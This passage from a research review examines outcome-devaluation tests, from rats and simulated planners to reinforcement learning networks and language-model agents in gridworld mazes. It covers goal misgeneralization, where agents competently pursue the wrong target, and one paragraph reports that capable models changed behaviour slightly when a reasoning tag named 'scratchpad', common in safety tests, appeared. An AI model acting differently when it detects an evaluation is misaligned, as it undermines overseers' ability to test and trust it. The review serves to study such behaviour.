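Further experiments in the same paper ruled out several other explanations. Exposing the rats to the pellets in the chamber after they had acquired the aversion at home did not reduce their pressing. The home cage itself was not the cause, because the result was the same when the rats acquired the aversion in a second lever-style chamber, with equal exposure to both chambers and the same method of delivering pellets. A fourth experiment tested whether illness in the chamber had simply made the chamber itself more unpleasant, and found that this did not fully explain the result. Bouton and colleagues suggest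 that rats store information about the context along with the food when they learn to press. They advise caution about inferring a habit when devaluation took place in a different context.

Sometimes the aversion itself fails to transfer to the test context. Amaya, Stott and Smith, in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, studied rats that approach and press a lever because its appearance signals food, although the food comes whether they press or not. In their first experiment, eight rats received lithium chloride after eating and eight received harmless saline. The first two treatments took place in transport boxes and the later ones in the test chambers. When the lithium chloride group moved to the chambers, they ate more pellets again (p = 0.021), so the aversion had not fully transferred, and their lever pressing stayed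 high. After further treatment in the chambers, they ate little and pressed much less. A second experiment showed that lithium chloride without pellets did not account for the drop in pressing.

The two cases call for different checks. If the rats still like the food in the test chamber, they have a reason to keep pressing, and offering them the food there will reveal the problem. If they reject the food but press anyway, as in the experiments by Bouton and colleagues, they will pass this check even though the devaluation has not affected their pressing.

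A delay after feeding can produce a similar separation. In one set of experiments, rats learned to press two levers for two different foods, then spent an hour in a separate feeding cage with unlimited access to one of the foods. When tested immediately or two hours after the meal, they pressed less on the lever for that food. Five hours after the meal, they still ate less of it than of the other food, but their pressing on the two levers no longer differed reliably. A difference in the expected direction remained and came close to significance in one experiment (p = 0.06), so the effect may have shrunk without disappearing. Other rats had the meal in the lever chamber, and five hours later they clearly favoured the lever for the other food, whereas rats fed in a separate cage did not. Habit is an unlikely explanation, since neither a few hours' delay nor the location of a meal should turn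 a goal-directed action into a habit.

Experiments on people face a related problem. *The evaluation of devaluation* used money instead of food to avoid some of the difficulties of devaluing snacks for participants, and found no more habitual responding after long training than after short training. It attributes apparent habits in earlier experiments to incomplete devaluation.

### A planner that keeps pressing

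A rat that keeps pressing for a food it knows is bad may still be consulting the food's value. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, showed that this is possible using a simulated agent that has no habits and stores no action values. The agent plans every choice from a learned model of what leads to what, yet under some conditions it keeps pressing for food that has made it ill.

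The simulated task has six states. In the first, the agent can press a lever to obtain a pellet. It can then eat the pellet, which leads to a pleasant state worth 1, or leave it, which leads to a neutral state worth 0. During aversion training the agent starts with the pellet in front of it and no lever present, and eating now leads to illness, worth −3. Agents in the control condition also experience illness, but not after eating. The agent knows what each state is worth and learns the probabilities of moving between them by counting. It calculates the value of an action as

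Q(s, a) = r(s) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where r(s) is the reward of the current state, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. It then chooses with a softmax rule.

What sets this agent apart is that it does not assume that all its experience comes from one world. It supposes that each trial belongs to a hidden context, or latent cause, and that each cause has its own transition probabilities. On every trial it works out which cause is probably active from six on-or-off features (three for the lever and three for the surroundings), the starting state and what happens after each action. Before it looks at this evidence, the probabilities on trial t are

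P(old cause k) = N_k/(t + α)  and  P(new cause) = α/(t + α)

where N_k is the number of earlier trials assigned to cause k, and α sets how readily the agent supposes a new cause. Garrett and colleagues set α to one ten-millionth, so the agent is very reluctant to do so.

The agents received 30 trials of lever training, 15 trials with the pellet, 15 trials in the same surroundings without it, and then one lever test and one eating test. Each condition had 20 simulations of four agents. When aversion training took place in the same surroundings as lever training, agents that had been ill after eating pressed less than controls (t = −6.16, p < 0.001). When it took place in different surroundings, the two groups pressed about equally (t = −0.17, p = 0.87). The interaction between surroundings and aversion was significant (F(1, 76) = 19.81, p < 0.001). In both cases the agents refused the pellet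 in the eating test. Bouton and colleagues found the same pattern in rats.

The agents' assignment of trials to causes explains the result. When the surroundings stayed the same, the agents assigned most trials in every phase to a single cause, so the illness changed the model they used when deciding whether to press. When the illness occurred in different surroundings, they assigned it to a second cause. When the lever reappeared in the original surroundings, they returned to the first cause, under which pellets were still good. The eating test took place in the original surroundings but without a lever, so three features matched each cause. Because the test also started with a pellet, as aversion training had, the agents favored the second cause.

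A rough calculation shows how the features have this effect. After a feature has been present on 30 trials, its probability of being absent on the next is 1/32 under the old cause and 1/2 under a new one. Each feature that disappears therefore favours a new cause by 16 to 1, and each that stays favours the old one by about 2 to 1. If the agent ate a pellet on all 30 trials, the unusual start and the illness each favour a new cause by a further factor of 6. The prior favours the old cause by 300 million to 1. After the first illness, the odds are about 2 to 1 for a new cause if all six features disappear, but about 15,000 to 1 against it if only the three lever features do.

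Longer training can have the same effect as different surroundings. Garrett and colleagues doubled lever training to 60 trials and kept the surroundings the same. The difference in pressing between agents with and without the aversion was no longer significant (t = −1.45, p = 0.16), although the agents still refused the pellets. Experimenters who saw this result in rats would normally call it a habit. In the agents, a longer run of good pellets made the first bad one more surprising, so they more often assigned the illness to a new cause. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that rats' resistance to devaluation after long training came from eating many pellets while hungry, although that experiment changed the rats' hunger rather than making them ill.

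The same rough calculation suggests that this last result depends partly on how the agents approximate the probabilities. They track competing explanations with 3,000 samples, called particles. After 60 training trials, the odds against a new cause on the first illness are about 1,300 to 1, so two or three particles will usually include one, and later illnesses will favour those particles. After 30 trials, usually no particle will include a new cause. An exact calculation seems to favour a separate cause after 15 illnesses, with either length of training. Garrett and colleagues do not claim that brains use particles, but the contrast they report seems to require some limit of this kind.

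The p-values here are also weaker evidence about rats than p-values from an animal experiment would be. Running more simulations can make almost any difference between conditions significant, so a low p-value shows that the model reliably behaves this way, not that rats do. The evidence about rats comes from how well the model matches their behaviour, including a detail it was not obviously designed to produce. Agents took longer to stop eating when they became ill in the original surroundings, because the illnesses had to outweigh a history of good pellets. After 30 good pellets, if an illness is three times as bad as a pellet is good, that takes about ten illnesses. Garrett and colleagues report a similar pattern in rats.

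They also acknowledge cases the model handles badly. When an experimenter devalues food by feeding the rat, the rat's fullness is part of the context, and inferring a new context from it would tend to reduce pressing. The model also has trouble with rats that keep pressing after the experimenter has broken the link between pressing and food. A new cause would start with no expectation that the lever brings food, so pressing should fall. They think brains probably use simpler, habit-like methods as well. Their result shows only that continued pressing is not enough by itself to show a value-blind policy, even with a successful eating test.

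### From rats to networks

The gridworld test with grey chests resembles the procedure that misled experimenters about rats. The devaluation phase has open chests and no keys, while the test has closed chests and keys. A recurrent agent could treat these as two different tasks, much as the simulated planner did. It would then collect keys as before, even though it had learned during devaluation that open grey chests are worthless.

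An equivalent of the eating test would be to offer the agent open grey chests and some other source of reward in the mazes used for the key test. If it still heads for the chests, the devaluation has not worked in those mazes. If it avoids them but collects keys for closed chests, the rat experiments suggest repeating the devaluation phase in the test mazes, with the same layout and display but no keys. If keys were present, the agent could learn directly that collecting them brings nothing. If the agent collects fewer keys only after this second devaluation, the first key test underestimated how well it tracks value.

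In the hunger experiments, rats did not adjust their lever pressing to a new level of hunger until they had eaten the food at that level. Similarly, an agent cannot respond to a change in the chest's value if the experimenter sets the reward to zero in the program but never tells the agent or lets it open a worthless chest. If the agent then kept collecting keys, this would not be evidence that its policy ignores the chest's value.

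The size of these effects in animals is a poor guide to their size in networks. A change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing, but rats become hungry and full throughout their lives, whereas a network may never have seen a grey chest. Steinfeld's rats also spent equal time in each chamber before the test, so the second chamber was familiar even though the lever had never been there. A comparable network would need to see the altered mazes, without keys, during training. Otherwise its response might fall because the pictures are new, which Steinfeld's procedure largely avoided. The finding that habits depend on their context more than goal-directed actions do may not hold for networks either, since a network may not contain two such processes.

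Rats also learn from each unrewarded press during the test, so a test in one chamber can affect the next, and experimenters have to vary the order between animals. This learning also makes the change Steinfeld saw between the first and second extinction sessions hard to interpret. An experimenter can prevent this carryover in a network by freezing its weights and clearing its memory between tests.

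Psychologists cannot copy a rat, so they must use other rats to find out how it would have pressed without an aversion. With eight in a group, one unusual rat can affect the result a good deal. Steinfeld left one rat out of the analysis of the 16-rat experiment because it pressed far more than the others. With a network, the experimenter can compare identical copies, as Schulz and Scheuber recommend. Any difference between the copies then comes from the treatment or from chance in the agent's choices and the mazes, and more test runs will reduce the part due to chance. But testing more copies of one network does not increase the number of trained agents in the experiment. Another network with the same design and different random starting weights may have learned to rely on the colour of the chests where the first relied on the shape of the keys, so a claim about the training method requires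 several networks trained separately.

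## Trained reinforcement learning networks outside their training conditions

Reinforcement learning researchers seldom devalue an outcome, but they often change a trained agent's surroundings while leaving its rewards the same. If the agent then does worse, the cause is something other than a loss of value. These experiments give a rough idea of how much a change of context alone can reduce performance. They also show that an agent's competence, its value estimates and its choice of target can change separately, although a single count of responses can't distinguish these changes.

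### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, changed only the agents' starting situations. They used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four methods, 160 agents in all. Each agent then took over a robot partway through another agent's run. To choose the takeover points, they recorded 200 runs by the first agent, kept the 100 with the highest total reward and sampled five moments from each. A takeover failed if the robot fell within the next 500 steps.

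The robot, the physics and the rewards were the same as in training. The first agent rarely fell when it continued by itself, so the situations were also manageable. The table gives failure rates for two common training methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), when both agents had learned by the same method.

| Robot | SAC agent carries on | Another SAC agent takes over | PPO agent carries on | Another PPO agent takes over |
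|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Each humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over had to move the body into its own posture without falling. This may be difficult for any agent, in which case the failures partly reflect a harder task.

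Most of these failures seem to have been avoidable. Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents that often started from states they had visited earlier in training, especially states to which they currently assigned a low value. These agents failed in 5.8% of humanoid takeovers from ordinary SAC agents, compared with 38.0% without this training. Starting from states in other agents' runs also helped if there were enough other agents. The failure rate was 13.2% with sixteen other agents but 55.7% with only one, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's runs. Lan and colleagues also mention a later method, by Yin and others, that restarts agents from past states they are uncertain about.

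An SAC agent includes a critic, a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Lan and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in the agent's own states with those at the takeover points. The averages below are for takeovers from other SAC agents.

| Robot | Agent's own states | Takeovers that succeeded | Takeovers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
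| Walker | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

In the humanoid, the estimate was little more than half its usual size even when the agent succeeded after taking over. In those cases, the agent earned 2,733 over the next 500 steps, almost the same as the 2,743 earned by the agent it replaced.

The critic's low estimate of 305 was probably wrong, even allowing for reward the agent lost in its first few steps after takeover. In ordinary runs, the SAC agents earned about 5,650 in 1,000 steps, or 5.65 per step. Assuming a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the value of that reward is 565, close to the critic's 590. After a successful takeover, the agent earned about 92 less over 500 steps than it would have at its ordinary rate. Even if it lost all 92 immediately, the value at the moment of takeover would be about 473, well above 305.

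So the value estimate fell even though no outcome had lost its worth and the agent performed nearly as well as usual. Shrinking features could produce this pattern, but Lan and colleagues did not measure them. The result suggests that researchers should not use a critic to check whether a devaluation has worked, because a lower estimate in a maze with grey chests may mean only that the maze is unfamiliar. The hopper's critic had a different weakness. Its estimates were almost the same in all three cases, even though the agent failed in a third of takeovers.

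### Atari games made easier

A robot in an unusual posture faces a situation that is physically different as well as unfamiliar. Changing a video game's colours comes closer to changing only what the agent observes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed colours and other features of Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. They tested trained agents on 17 games with one to four changes each, most of which should leave a game as easy as before or make it easier.

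About 130 people played 15 of the games to test whether the changes made them harder. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player but also increased the reward for a robbery. They fell more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. People always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They could also keep learning during the altered game, whereas the agents could not. The comparison still makes it unlikely that most of the changes made the games harder.

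The agents did much worse. The table shows average scores for PPO agents and for agents trained with IMPALA, which in this study also had a more complex network.

| Game and change | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: the agent's boxer is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| *Breakout*: the paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| *Breakout*: all the blocks are red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
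| *Pong*: the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| *Fishing Derby*: the fish are on different sides | 41 | −98 | 34 | 27 |
| *Frostbite*: the ice floes are aligned and still | 301 | 9 | 281 | 0 |
| *Kangaroo*: there are no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |

The *Kangaroo* result looks the most dramatic but is hard to interpret. The player earns points by punching monkeys, so removing them takes away a source of reward as well as a danger. The agents earned none of the points still available from fruit and the kangaroo's joey, but removing the monkeys both changed the context and eliminated an outcome.

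The colour changes are cleaner tests because they leave the rules and scoring unchanged. The PPO agent's score in *Breakout* fell by 99% when the paddle and ball were red, but did not fall when the blocks were red. If an experimenter devalued an outcome and recoloured an object at the same time, the recolouring alone could have any effect from none to a nearly complete loss of score.

The PPO agents received their images in greyscale, so a new colour reached them as a new brightness. A red boxer that stands out clearly to a person might almost match the brightness of the ring in greyscale. Part of the fall may therefore come from poor visibility rather than unfamiliarity. Either way, the cause lies in the image, since colour changes had very little effect on agents that Blüml and colleagues gave information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Most of the changes to the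 gameplay still lowered these agents' scores.

In *Pong*, an agent can come to depend on a cue that has no bearing on its reward. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use this cue to return the ball. When the opponent stands still, the cue disappears and the PPO agent loses heavily, although the reward for a point is unchanged. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would have suggested that the agent was following the ball.

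The same change can also have opposite effects on different networks. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the enemies in *Amidar* with pigs, the PPO agent's score rose from 1,052 to 1,313, while the score of i-DQN, an agent that learns action values, fell from 666 to 70. An experimenter therefore cannot use one network's generalization decrement to estimate another's, even if both were trained on the same game.

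These figures are scores rather than the response counts used in a devaluation test. A low score does not necessarily mean fewer responses, since an agent that scores −98 in *Fishing Derby* may have stopped casting its line or may be casting it constantly in the wrong place.

### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young (2026), comes closer to counting responses. In their task, an agent moves through an 8-by-8 maze towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps. The researchers trained 298 agents, some on one object and others on two in succession. In some cases the training mazes also contained a second object that gave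 no reward.

The researchers then tested each agent on 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape it had not encountered in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

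P(A over B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

This is the softmax rule for two options on a different scale. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs were used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were correct. Training had not required this consistency, because an agent never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

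These agents had no information about the value of the unfamiliar objects, so their consistent preferences are not evidence that they were comparing the objects' value. A policy insensitive to value would produce equally consistent choices if it responded more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others.

The closest measure of reduced responding is how often an agent reached neither object. Brown and Young do not report an overall rate, but they included "no object" as a competitor in the Elo system and set its score to zero. Average object scores were negative, so agents typically did not pursue most objects. For example, an object with a score of −200 would beat "no object" only 24% of the time.

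Their model of how training shapes these preferences makes it possible to be more specific. The model gives each object a value v, and an agent alone in a maze with that object reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a goal g changes the value of every other object x according to its similarity to g. If training runs until the values settle, then

v(x) = v₀(x) + [v(g) − v₀(g)] · k(x, g)/k(g, g)

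where v₀ is the value before training and k measures similarity. Brown and Young publish the fitted similarities and starting values. For an agent trained on a red cross, they imply the following figures.

| Object in the maze | Value | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Blue cross | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Red ring | −1.34 | 0.21 |
| Blue ring | −2.20 | 0.10 |

This is a generalization gradient like the one for pigeons pecking at coloured keys. Responding falls as the object becomes less like the trained one, even without any devaluation. Under the model, an agent in a maze with both rings and no cross would reach neither ring in about 73% of episodes. These figures are rough because the model uses one set of parameters for all 298 agents.

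Losing the trained shape lowers this agent's probability of reaching the object much more than losing the trained colour does. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. There were exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. By the same calculation, turning its diamond blue would reduce its probability of reaching the diamond from 0.81 to 0.44.

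In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent did the opposite and followed colour rather than shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so the type of network cannot be the whole explanation. The particular shapes probably matter, and so may the amount of training, which was 200 million steps for the yellow line and 3 million per object for Brown and Young's agents. Experimenters would therefore need to measure how much colour matters to the agent with the grey chests.

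Brown and Young also found that a preference can persist through later training in which the original object no longer appears. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one trained only on the cross. They trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

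### When the actor and the critic disagree

In the humanoid takeovers, value estimates fell while performance held up. Langosco and colleagues found a different mismatch in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, which showed that the coin had not been its target.

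Langosco and colleagues also compared the value estimates of the agent's critic for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions, had been aiming for the same place, the agent should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times.

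The actor learns from the critic's estimates, but only in situations that arise during training. The agent never walked through the final wall during training, so the actor had not learned to act in line with the critic's estimates there. Similarly, after a devaluation, a critic might assign a low value to the grey chests while the actor continues to collect keys, or the reverse. The actor alone determines what the agent does, so the critic's estimates cannot replace a count of responses.

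Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failure, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong thing. To tell them apart, they suggest asking whether a goal-seeking or a reactive policy would be more likely to produce the agent's path. A goal-seeking policy heads for a particular square, while a reactive one responds to whatever is in front of the agent. They tested this method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong place came from a goal-seeking policy, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a familiar route.

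This kind of method could help explain why an agent collects fewer keys. An agent that wanders aimlessly can probably no longer navigate, while one that heads efficiently for something else still can. But the method could not show that the agent tracks value, because a policy that ignores value but copes well with unfamiliar mazes also produces efficient paths, as the CoinRun agent did.

A little variety in training can greatly reduce these failures. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test. Two agents with the same training reward and nearly the same training levels may therefore respond very differently to a changed test.

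### Surplus keys

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the keys-and-chests experiment, one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks. They adapted it from an existing maze game, following Barnett's 2019 proposal. The experiment changes the ratio of keys to chests but not the value of a chest, so it tests a change of context rather than devaluation.

The evidence for hoarding is mostly descriptive. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavior and plot the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes, but they do not report how many keys it collected. Average reward also falls when an agent gets stuck or wanders about, so it does not measure hoarding.

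The agent kept collecting keys after it had as many as it could use. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would do this, but so would one that had learned to approach any key it encountered. The training mazes had two chests for every key, so every key was useful and the agent had no reason to learn when it had enough.

The agent's occasional attempts to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen fit the second explanation slightly better. A learned tendency to approach images of keys would lead the agent to the icons, while an agent that valued having keys would gain nothing by chasing icons of keys it already had. But this is weak evidence, because an agent that valued keys might also have mistaken the icons for extra keys.

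Hoarding also does not require a strong preference for keys. The discount factor in training was 0.999, so a fifty-step detour to fetch a useless key reduces the value of the next chest by only about 5%, as long as the agent still reaches the chest in time, and a slight preference for keys could outweigh that loss.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers two candidate goals but does not include a habit of approaching keys as an alternative. In levels with surplus keys, such a habit would produce much the same behavior as the goal that rewards keys as well as chests, so comparing the two goals does not rule out the habit either.

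Changing the proportions also cannot show whether key collecting depends on the chests' value, because that value stayed the same throughout. The agent that hoarded keys might have stopped collecting them if the chests had become worthless.

### Retrained agents and frozen agents

The agents in the experiments above had frozen weights during the test. Other studies let the network continue learning after a change, so they address a different question. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) simulated habit formation with an agent made of two recurrent networks. A control network chooses the actions, and a default network learns to imitate it while staying as simple as possible. The training objective penalises the control network for departing from the default.

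The agent first had between 100 and 2,000 trials in which it could press a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with 50% probability, or take "leisure", which always gave 0.1. Then came 750 trials in which pressing gave nothing. In one version, leisure still gave 0.1. In another, it gave either 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability, so pressing meant missing out on a larger reward. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the longer the first phase had lasted, the more likely the agent still was to press at the end of the 750 trials. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

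The penalty explains why. For a given default policy π₀, the best policy for the control network is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/α)

where r(a) is the average reward of action a and α is the weight of the penalty, which was 0.1. Suppose that after long training the default network presses with probability 0.95. In the version where leisure gives 0.1, the best policy still presses with probability 0.87. In the version where leisure gives 0.6 on average, it presses with probability 0.05. In time the default network follows the control network and pressing declines further, but at first the agent should go on pressing even if it has learned the new rewards perfectly. Persistent responding in this agent therefore does not imply a value-blind policy. The new rewards affect its choices but have to compete with the cost of breaking a habit.

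An agent that keeps learning during such a test becomes familiar with the new situation, so generalization decrement should have largely disappeared by the end of 750 trials. But every unrewarded press also teaches the agent to press less, so the result reflects how quickly it relearns. A frozen network cannot adjust its weights, so its first responses show the effects of earlier training, including any decrement. Moskovitz and colleagues also changed what the lever produced without changing the reward's value, so their simulation would not have been a devaluation test even with frozen weights.

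The same paper includes an experiment based on the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink colour. The agents trained for 8,000 trials with the irrelevant feature blanked out, so they received no word when they had to name the colour, for example. Both the two-network agent and a control network trained alone reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then froze the weights and presented both features together for 100 trials, with the same correct answers and rewards as before.

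The two-network agent still answered correctly on the vast majority of trials, while the control network alone did significantly worse. This closely parallels external inhibition in animals, with the added feature in place of the new light. Moskovitz and colleagues also compared each agent's action probabilities with and without the added feature, and found a larger difference in the control network alone. This comparison does not depend on rewards, and an experimenter could make it in the gridworld by testing the same frozen agent in mazes that differ only in whether the chests are gold or grey.

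None of these experiments devalued an outcome for a trained network and compared it with a copy tested under the same altered conditions but with the outcome's value unchanged. Garrett and colleagues had controls of this kind, but their simulated planner contained no neural network, and Schulz and Scheuber only proposed comparing identical copies. The existing figures for networks show how far performance can fall when only the context changes. However, they come from different agents and tasks, so an experimenter cannot subtract them from the fall in a devaluation test.

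## Language-model agents in altered tasks

Unlike the networks in the mazes and video games, an agent built on a language model can read, and it receives its whole situation as text. The underlying model has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of writing. Developers make it act by running it in a loop, where it reads the task and the current state, writes an action and reads the result. The agent's test context is all of that text, including details a person would skip.

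### What an altered context is

Suppose a language-model agent plays the key-and-chest game from a typed map. An experimenter could reword the rules, for instance by writing "collect" instead of "pick up", or replace the map with a list of coordinates. The experimenter could also remove the line that reports the reward after every move, or have the agent answer a question about chests before it moves. None of these changes affects what a chest is worth, but a devaluation test is likely to include some changes of this kind, because announcing the devaluation adds a sentence to the text the agent reads and withholding feedback removes the reward line.

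Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes in an agent's weights from changes in its context, the text it takes as input. Starting a new conversation removes the changes in context but keeps any changes in the weights. If the weights stay frozen during the devaluation phase, the fact that the chests are now worthless can affect the agent's choices only while the record of that phase is still in its context. The test then starts with a long record of unrewarded play in the context, which may be unlike anything in the agent's training.

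It is hard to be sure whether an altered task is new to a language model. A gridworld network is trained only on mazes its designer generated, so a grey chest is clearly new to it. A language model's training text probably includes game manuals, puzzles and many kinds of typed maps, and few experimenters can search it.

A change in wording can also alter behaviour because the model recognises the new phrase from another context. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied the name of the tag that marked where a model should write its reasoning. The name generally had little effect, but in the most capable quarter of the models, a tag that mentioned a scratchpad changed behaviour slightly. Many published safety tests use this tag, and the result is consistent with a suspicion among researchers that models have learned to act differently when it appears.

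Researchers sometimes infer that a task was unfamiliar to an agent because the agent failed at it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid most of a maze from their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, until it came close enough to see each part. The agent retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, made the same mistakes except running into walls. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the models had not trained on similar problems. This explanation may be right, but the failures are the main evidence for it, so it does not help an experimenter predict which other changes will cause trouble.

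### A key with nothing to open

In their main experiments, Arghal and colleagues showed the agent the whole maze as a grid of symbols and asked for one move at a time. Some mazes contained a key, which the agent picked up automatically by stepping on its square. The agent had 30 moves to reach the goal, and the researchers ran each version about 100 times.

| Maze | Runs in which the agent took the key | Baseline |
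|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal | 100% | The agent cannot reach the goal without the key |
| The door is gone | 17.0% | None, because no runs used the same maze without a key |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it | 67.3% | Unreported for the same maze without a key; 50% if the agent has no preference |

The first figure shows only that the agent solved the task every time, since any agent that reached the goal would have taken the key.

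The 17% is harder to interpret, because an agent that happened to cross the key's square would pick up the key without having aimed for it. The figure should be compared with how often the agent crosses the same square when it is empty. As a second sign of attraction, Arghal and colleagues report that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves took it towards the key. This figure needs a baseline too. In an open grid, every step brings the agent either closer to a given square or farther from it, so an agent with no interest in the key might move towards it about half the time. The share would be higher if the keys tended to lie away from the goal, because non-optimal moves also tend to lead away from the goal.

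The 67.3% is better evidence, because an agent choosing between the paths at random would seldom produce such an uneven split in about 100 runs. But the agent may prefer one path for a reason unrelated to the key, such as a tendency to move right before moving down. Arghal and colleagues also ran the same mazes without the key, and how often the agent took the same path there would show whether the key explains the preference.

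Their other results do not rule out such a tendency. They reflected, rotated or transposed ordinary mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant change in performance across 300 pairs. But they counted a move as correct if it lay on any shortest path, so an agent that always went right first would score as well as one that chose at random. The changes probably did not make the mazes unfamiliar either, because the mirror image of a random maze is another random maze.

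Arghal and colleagues also report that the key in the two-path maze lowered the agent's success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%. With so few runs, chance could easily produce that difference. They found that the agent's paths with and without the key overlapped by only 66% on average, but two runs in the same keyless maze would also differ whenever the agent took a different path.

Removing the door made the key worthless, as in a devaluation test, but it also removed the door's symbol from the maze. The agent's instructions stayed the same. They still explained keys and doors, showed a door in an example map and told the agent that it must pick up the key before it could open the door. The fall from 100% to 17% could have come from an agent that worked out what the key was for, or from one with a value-blind policy of fetching keys when a door is in view. An experimenter could separate the two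 by leaving the door in the maze but opening a gap in the wall beside it, so that the key would be useless with both symbols still present.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent sometimes took a useless key because the goal in its instructions competed with associations from its training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they included several lines about keys even when there was no door. Deleting those lines would test this, although it would also alter the context. Newer agents may be harder to distract than the one tested, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from 2025. Arghal and colleagues ran it with little reasoning because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense mazes.

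### The proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber designed their experiment to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. One theory attributes it to weak goal-directed control, the other to excessive habit. Two identical copies of an agent earn rewards for their responses to cues, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, with or without announcing it, and both copies face the cues again without feedback.

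If excess habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome. That copy should still encode which response earns which outcome, and silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses should make it sensitive to value again. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding, both should encode poorly which response earns which outcome, and silencing that part should make no difference. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment.

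Generalization decrement could hide habitual responding in these tests. An agent that has always read a reward after each response now reads nothing, or reads that feedback is off, and this change alone may make it respond less. After extensive training, rats' lever pressing did not depend on the food's value but still fell in a second chamber. If an agent with long training behaved in the same way, experimenters might wrongly reject the habit theory. An agent told that feedback is off may also stop responding because it takes the announcement as an instruction.

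Schulz and Scheuber recommend using an identical copy that skips the devaluation as a baseline, which solves part of this problem. Because a language model draws each word partly at random, they compare repeated runs of the copies rather than single replies. But the untreated copy misses the whole devaluation phase, including its unfamiliar text and its run of zeros, as well as the loss of value. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge this problem in general terms, writing that to show that one feature of a history matters, the control copy must go through the same history with only that feature removed. In a devaluation test, this requires a sham devaluation, which repeats the phase without the loss of value.

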